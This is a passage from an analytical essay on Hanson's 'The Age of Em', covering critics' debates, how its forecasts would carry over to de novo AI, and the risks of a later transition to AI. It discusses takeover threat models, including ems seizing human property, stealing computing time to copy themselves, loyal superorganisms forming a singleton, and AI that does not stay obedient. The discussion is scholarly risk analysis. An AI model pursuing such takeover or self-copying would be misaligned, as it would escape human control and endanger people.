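In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that people who have to be creative, think carefully or persuade others need different motives. He argued that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody thinks torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution. Hanson also thinks that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery,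 because an owner has to pay for the hardware anyway. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he reported that he had since read about the economics of slavery and still could not find a rationale for Caplan's view.

Hanson has the better evidence on torture, though it comes from employers who could not experiment on spare copies of their workers. That evidence doesn't settle whether ems would be docile. If some of the most brilliant people are also unusually obliging, employers can select for both traits, and Hanson expects ems to be somewhat more submissive than today's workers.

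The two men then tried to measure how much this matters. Caplan had estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if ems were robot-like slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and in *Hanson's Predictions* he lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages because he thought Caplan had misread them, disputed a word or declined to judge. By his count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those disagreements came from the idea that ems are robot-like, and without them the figure falls to 31%.

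Hanson's count favors him, since Caplan's response to three of the seven passages listed as agreements was "Very vague, but ok". Without those three, Caplan disagreed with 12 of 16 passages, or 75%. The exercise only measures how often one critic agreed with Hanson, but it does show how much depends on the ems' personalities, since half the disagreements came from that premise. In another Econlib post, Caplan placed Hanson at the 20th percentile of social scientists for accuracy, but at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts he makes.

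Caplan's other main complaint is that the book neglects biological humans. He estimates that they get about 2% of it, and says an author with no view on whether ems are people would have given humans half. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans during the em era, so equal treatment would have made the book very short. But Caplan thinks something terrible could happen to them. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40% per calendar year, because ems live through millennia in that time. His figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, a year contains a thousand subjective years, or about 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance falls to 18%, which is still alarming for people who expect a comfortable retirement. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable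 hope", not a guarantee.

Alexander accepts most of what Hanson says about an em economy but thinks ems' minds would be altered much more than Hanson expects. Drugs can already sharpen concentration or suppress sexual desire, and edits to an em could do the same without the side effects. Employers might keep every worker permanently on the equivalent of a strong stimulant, or control the part of its mind that produces pleasure. Alexander expects such ems to be effectively inhuman and not to fall in love.

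In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that most features of the human mind exist because they are useful. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and workers who ignore office relationships often lose out to those who don't. So he expects competition to repair and reuse these features rather than remove them. This is plausible for the first ems, because crude changes to a complicated system usually make it worse, but it is less convincing for later ones. A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that an em which did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong reason to keep looking for changes that save computing power.

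Yudkowsky objects to Hanson's method. He finds its economic premises too conservative and would be "shocked to see the future turn out this normal", but he also thinks that anyone who accepts those premises would struggle to explain why the future won't be at least this strange. Caplan thinks the em world is far too different from the present. When he wrote on Econlib that the world economy would never double in as little as a year, Yudkowsky asked him in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could overcome.

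### Which forecasts would survive if AI came instead

Caplan thinks the choice of path makes only a modest difference, because robot-like ems would resemble AI. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group ten years after the book came out, Hanson said it was about "a certain kind of AI". A forecast about ems carries over better to other kinds of AI if it assumes only that minds compete and are cheap to copy than if it also relies on human psychology.

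| Forecast | What it relies on | With de novo AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to the cost of running a worker | Cheap copies and competition | Holds wherever AI can fully replace people |
| The economy grows much faster | Factories can make workers | Holds if AI can do most work |
| Copies of a few minds do most of the work | Cheap copies and differences in ability | Holds, with a few AI systems in place of a few people |
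| Employers make copies for one short task | Cheap copies that accept being ended | Holds, and more easily |
| Minds run at many speeds | Cost proportional to speed | Partly holds |
| Fast minds that work together stay close together | The speed of light | Holds |
| Clans act as families, firms and parties | Shared memories and human loyalty | Doubtful |
| Workers need breaks and eventually retire | Human fatigue and ageing | Mostly fails |
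| Workers marry, worship and swear | Human psychology | Fails |
| Humans live on their investments | Machines respect human property | Depends on who controls the AI and what it wants |

The forecasts that carry over are mostly about costs. They are the least distinctive in the book, because an economist could reach most of them without knowing anything about brains.

Some of these predictions would also hold for AI, but for different reasons. An em employer uses short-lived copies partly because ems get tired, and has to find people who don't mind ending when the task is done. AI developers could build a system that never tired and had no preference about continuing. An em employer gets a faster worker by running the same em on more hardware. AI developers can also choose between a small, quick system and a larger, slower one that gives better answers, so speed would be only one of several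 things they could pay for.

Hanson's forecast that members of a clan would pool their money and vote together is harder to apply to AI systems, because it depends on human loyalty. A million copies of one AI system would share their training much as clan members share a childhood. But they might cooperate even more closely than a clan, or have no interest in one another, depending on how people trained them.

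AI trained on human writing could fall between the two columns. It might pick up manners, moral language or an interest in status from its training, but it would not need sleep. Hanson's forecasts about conversation and culture might therefore fit it better than his forecasts about the working day. However, developers can change these habits with further training, so they would be a much less reliable basis for prediction than the habits of a copied brain.

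The largest difference is in what happens to ordinary humans. Hanson hopes ems would leave human property alone because they would have human friends and relatives and would rely on the same courts and banks as humans. De novo AI would have no human relatives. If it stayed obedient, its owners would keep everything it produced, as Caplan expects with robot-like ems, and people who owned none of it would depend on tax-funded support or charity. If it had its own aims and was much cleverer than humans, an analogy with how workers treat pensioners would be of little use, and forecasters would have to know those aims to predict anything about how it would treat humans.

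## What would follow an age of emulations

Humans living on investments in an em economy would need those investments to survive whatever came after it. Hanson expects the age of ems to last a year or two, so someone who retired at forty when it began could still have decades to live when it ended. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that something else may happen then, "I know not what", and that both humans and retired ems would care greatly about it.

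### How long the era would last

Each past era that Hanson identifies lasted seven to ten doublings of the economy, and in the Introduction to *The Age of Em* he supposes that the em era might last about ten. At one doubling a month, that is about ten months. The economy might then be ready for another era, perhaps one in which it doubles in hours.

How long this would feel depends on how fast a mind runs.

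| Mind | Speed compared with a human | Experience in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow retired em | one thousandth | about 9 hours |
| Human | the same | 1 year |
| Typical em | 1,000 times | 1,000 years |
| Very fast em | 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 years |

Hanson writes that the era may seem like "several millennia" to typical ems. This slightly overstates its length, since two calendar years at their speed would be two thousand subjective years.

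The calendar estimate also depends on the economy doubling every month. If it took 18 months to double, as in Hanson's growth model, ten doublings would take 15 years. The era might still last about ten careers in subjective time, because Hanson expects ems to run just fast enough to fit a career into one doubling.

Some of Hanson's critics think the em era would be far shorter because ems would build human-level AI within hours. He replied in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that, at past rates of progress, AI would take about three centuries to reach human level, which is twenty doublings of the economy at fifteen years each. If ems arrived when AI was halfway there, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months, at one a month. If half of the em economy's growth came from making more ems and half from innovation, the remaining progress would take twenty months.

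The critics imagine a million of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a human. As Hanson describes their calculation, this team would work a hundred billion times faster than the field's previous thousand or so researchers, and finish three centuries of research in a tenth of a second. He answered that progress rises much more slowly than the number of researchers, in some measured cases roughly as its square root. But the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of research would take about eight hours, roughly as the critics claimed.

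His better answer is that the team would cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow a great deal first. However, a trillion human-speed ems cost the same as a billion ems at the typical speed, and Hanson expects the era to contain many billions of ems. The em economy could therefore probably afford such a team, or a somewhat smaller one, before the era was due to end. He also pointed out that the same approach could speed up most other fields. In that case the whole economy would grow faster, and the era would be even shorter in calendar time.

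The assumption that AI would be halfway to human level when ems arrived now looks badly out of date. If AI were nine-tenths of the way there by then, only two of the twenty doublings would remain.

Something other than AI might also end the em era. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson observes that around the middle of each past era, people developed new ways to calculate and communicate, which seem to have made the next era possible. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers mathematics and writing, and industrial societies computers and electronic communication. He guessed that ems might invent a language for describing brain states, or better markets for pooling their beliefs. He called these guesses "crude speculations" from three data points, and they can't support a forecast.

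Hanson does expect the world to settle down over a much longer period. He calls the present a "dreamtime", in which people are rich enough to behave in ways that do not help them survive or leave descendants. He thinks physics must eventually limit growth and that most of our descendants will live near subsistence again unless a universe-wide government imposes strong regulation. Poor and hard-working ems would be closer to this long-run condition than we are, even if their era was short.

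### A second transition

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a world which reached emulation first would still face "a second transition", from emulation to AI, which he considered ultimately more powerful. Anna Salamon reached a similar conclusion in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued that emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design advanced AI, simulated humans can design it faster. Emulation would therefore lead to AI unless something permanently stopped the research.

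If emulations come before AI, the world must go through two transitions, and either could go badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the transition to emulations carries a 10% risk of its own. Developing emulations first would then be safer only if it cut the later risk from AI nearly in half, to below about 11%.

Emulations could reduce the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that AI would be less of a shock to a world already full of fast digital minds. The gap in ability between the AI and its overseers would be smaller, which would probably make the AI easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead, and so could develop AI without racing anyone.

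Salamon compared this lead to the four years when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. If a leading group's ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, four years would give them four thousand years to work on safety. She also noted that faster computers would speed up the ems too, so better hardware would not make AI faster relative to the ems studying it. At that speed, a three-month AI training run would last 250 years for an em watching it. The em would have plenty of time to examine the system, but would also have to wait that long to find out whether an idea had worked.

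The four thousand years would be much less useful if rivals soon had fast ems too, or if the leader used its own ems to make AI more capable instead of safer. *Superintelligence 27* concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but the overall effect is unclear once the risk of the second is included. The case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that humans can solve the control problem themselves and expects ems and AI to arrive at about the same time.

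AI will probably arrive long before ems. Salamon considered a mixed route, in which developers use a limited, partly controlled AI to create ems, who then design more advanced AI. This would require an AI able to solve the problems of emulation but not yet dangerous, and nobody knows whether AI development will pass through such a stage.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which different parts of the research succeed. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. They were less confident that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, which would increase the initial number of ems. On the first point, the safest time may already have passed, because fast enough computers are no longer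 likely to be the last requirement to be met.

Eckersley and Sandberg also connected the danger to computer security. Ems need computers to run on, so an em that could take over other people's machines could copy itself without paying for them. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively recommended open research and open-source software because they saw some reason to believe that people could secure the computers running ems. If people can't, openness might make things worse.

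### Better AI as a by-product

A project to create ems might never produce any. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that engineers would first achieve a crude emulation with "a distorted human-ish mind". He thought their work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even before that. Such an AI might not have human motives.

Salamon saw the same difficulty, since progress in any technology that emulation needs would also help people build brain-like AI. Anyone funding this research to make ems come first therefore has to ask whether it would speed up ems more than brain-like AI.

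*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* relies mainly on the 2025 *State of Brain Emulation* report. It examines the hope that ems could help in time, but does not consider whether they would have moral status or what further harm they might do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes a much firmer view, arguing that nobody can create a whole emulation without first creating partial ones, and that partial emulations would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. The post compares this to safety research on early forms of advanced AI, where results that get out speed up AI, and a small group that keeps them secret is probably too isolated to solve the safety problem by itself.

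The critic is less certain about brain mapping alone, saying in a discussion of the post that a project limited to connectomes would not produce an em and might or might not help AI. Language models have become very capable without a complete map of any human cortex, so such help may be less important than it seemed in 2014. But people learn from far less data than language models do, and a developer who discovered how they do it might still gain a great deal.

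### What each kind of mind would inherit

The best reason to want ems despite these risks is that they would start with human motives. Salamon called them "a relatively known quantity" and said they would have our values. She added that this has its downsides, and showed a slide of marching soldiers.

Vinge raised the same downside in 1993 when he wrote that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon". He thought much of our deadliness was unnecessary in a modern world, where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. Yet later in the essay he wrote that the best outcome we could hope for was for humans to become their own successors, because knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. He evidently thought human ancestry could make a powerful mind either more dangerous or kinder.

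A reader of *Superintelligence 27* suggested, in the spirit of Vinge's remark, that perhaps researchers should learn from elephants, which are intelligent and eat only plants. The reader said people worry about emulating humans partly because we descend from hunters and warriors. Another reader replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year, if not thousands.

AI built from scratch might lack both human aggression and human sympathy. Salamon argued that possible minds could have a far wider range of values than animals do, and that most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill us. An AI could therefore be very dangerous without being hostile, if it pursued a goal incompatible with human survival. Even if Vinge is right that such a mind might be more benign, its makers would still have to give it a reason to care about us.

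Human ancestry also doesn't guarantee that emulations would keep human values. *Superintelligence 27* points out that an emulation might have to be more accurate to preserve a person's values than to do her job. An employer would quickly notice if an emulation had lost its skill at accounting, but might take much longer to notice that it had become less kind.

An accurate em would at first have the values of the person scanned, but those values might change. Hanson expects ems to care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work than people in rich countries do now, and less about sharing and leisure, because ems would be poor and live more as farmers did. In his account of history, foragers enforced norms against violence and did not fight wars, while farmers, with much the same brains, fought wars and owned slaves. He believes that people's attitudes depend less on moral progress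 than on their circumstances. If so, human brains can support very different kinds of society, and ems could go through several in a thousand subjective years.

Caplan's fears for biological humans apply only to ems with human motives. On Econlib, he argued that humans would remain in charge of politics and business as long as AIs were psychologically robot-like. His argument depends on robot-like minds staying obedient, which many people who worry about de novo AI doubt.

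Competition could erode human values on either path. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explored futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates what makes life worthwhile. Salamon explained one way this could happen. If engineers could produce job skills without the traits that normally accompany them in humans, a mind with only the skills would be cheaper, and employers would have no reason to pay for the other traits. Ems would at least start with those traits. But in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg warned that the age of ems might soon develop into something much more radical, and that economists do not yet have good tools for analysing it.

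### Copies that act as one agent

Competition might also change who makes decisions. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of related ems whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

An employer could save an em at its most productive moment and make all its short-lived copies from that saved state. The copies would never be tired or bored, and Shulman thought this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An em that cared mainly about its own survival would try to avoid being deleted, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

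The same method could keep ems loyal. Their owner could put copies through staged tests, inspect their software for signs of their true motives, and replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its loyalties. A government could, for example, staff an entire police force with copies made from one saved state.

Some people might agree to live like this. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned toward, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and makes an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death for their country. Even a fairly selfish em would want its copies to be loyal to one another. If it makes two copies and cares equally about both, it will want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

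Shulman thought superorganisms would be formidable in war. A country of individuals would see it as a disaster to lose 90% of its population in destroying an enemy. A superorganism could treat such losses like everyday deletions and make new copies as soon as it had rebuilt the hardware.

Superorganisms would also be good at keeping agreements. Two rival states could send joint teams of loyal copies to inspect each other for forbidden technology, then reset the inspectors so that they took no secrets home. By extending such arrangements, superorganisms could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency in control of the world. It could end competition that destroys human values, but it could also impose a permanent tyranny. Shulman therefore recommended selecting and testing the first ems carefully, while humans still had influence over them.

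Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and not always necessary. The parts of an organism or small team are often very loyal to the whole, while those of a nation or species are much less so. Copies also have to adapt to different jobs, and a group that keeps returning to one saved mind loses what its copies have learned. He thought ems could get most of the same gains through property rights and contracts, since an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. He accepted that workers trained as copies of one em would cooperate a little better, but saw no reason for such groups to grow to the size of a civilisation.

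The size of the advantage matters greatly over such a short era. Suppose superorganisms start as 1% of the population and other ems double every month. If the superorganisms' growth rate is 10% higher, they will make up about 5% of the population after two years. If their growth rate is twice as high, they will be a majority within seven months. Shulman's severalfold gain in productivity would be more than enough for the faster takeover if it all went into growth, but it applies only to short tasks, and Hanson's objections suggest that the real advantage would be smaller.

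In the Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general. The argument may fit de novo AI better than it fits ems. Developers ordinarily start each copy of a language model from the same saved state for every conversation, whereas an em employer would have to find people willing to work that way. Identical copies are still not a single agent, because people can give them conflicting instructions and they may work against each other.

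### Values, number of actors and permanence

Ems' goals would at first be easier to predict than those of de novo AI. Early ems would have the motives of unusually productive people, whereas predicting an AI's goals would require knowing how its developers trained it and whether the training had worked. Ems' goals would become harder to predict as the ems adapted to their new conditions, possibly within months of calendar time.

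An em world would probably also begin with more independent actors than a world of de novo AI. Hundreds of clans would have different interests, and even if some became superorganisms, a single one spanning the world would be less likely still. De novo AI could begin with a few systems, each running as millions of similar copies. A single group therefore seems more likely to gain control of the world on the AI path, though competition between developers or governments might prevent it.

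An em world would probably be temporary. Salamon listed four outcomes that could last: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. A world run by AI could be more permanent if its dominant systems could pass on their aims to their successors. Otherwise it too might keep changing. Even if the em era lasted 15 years instead of one or two, a forecast for 20 years after the first cheap ems should mostly describe a world that ems no longer run.
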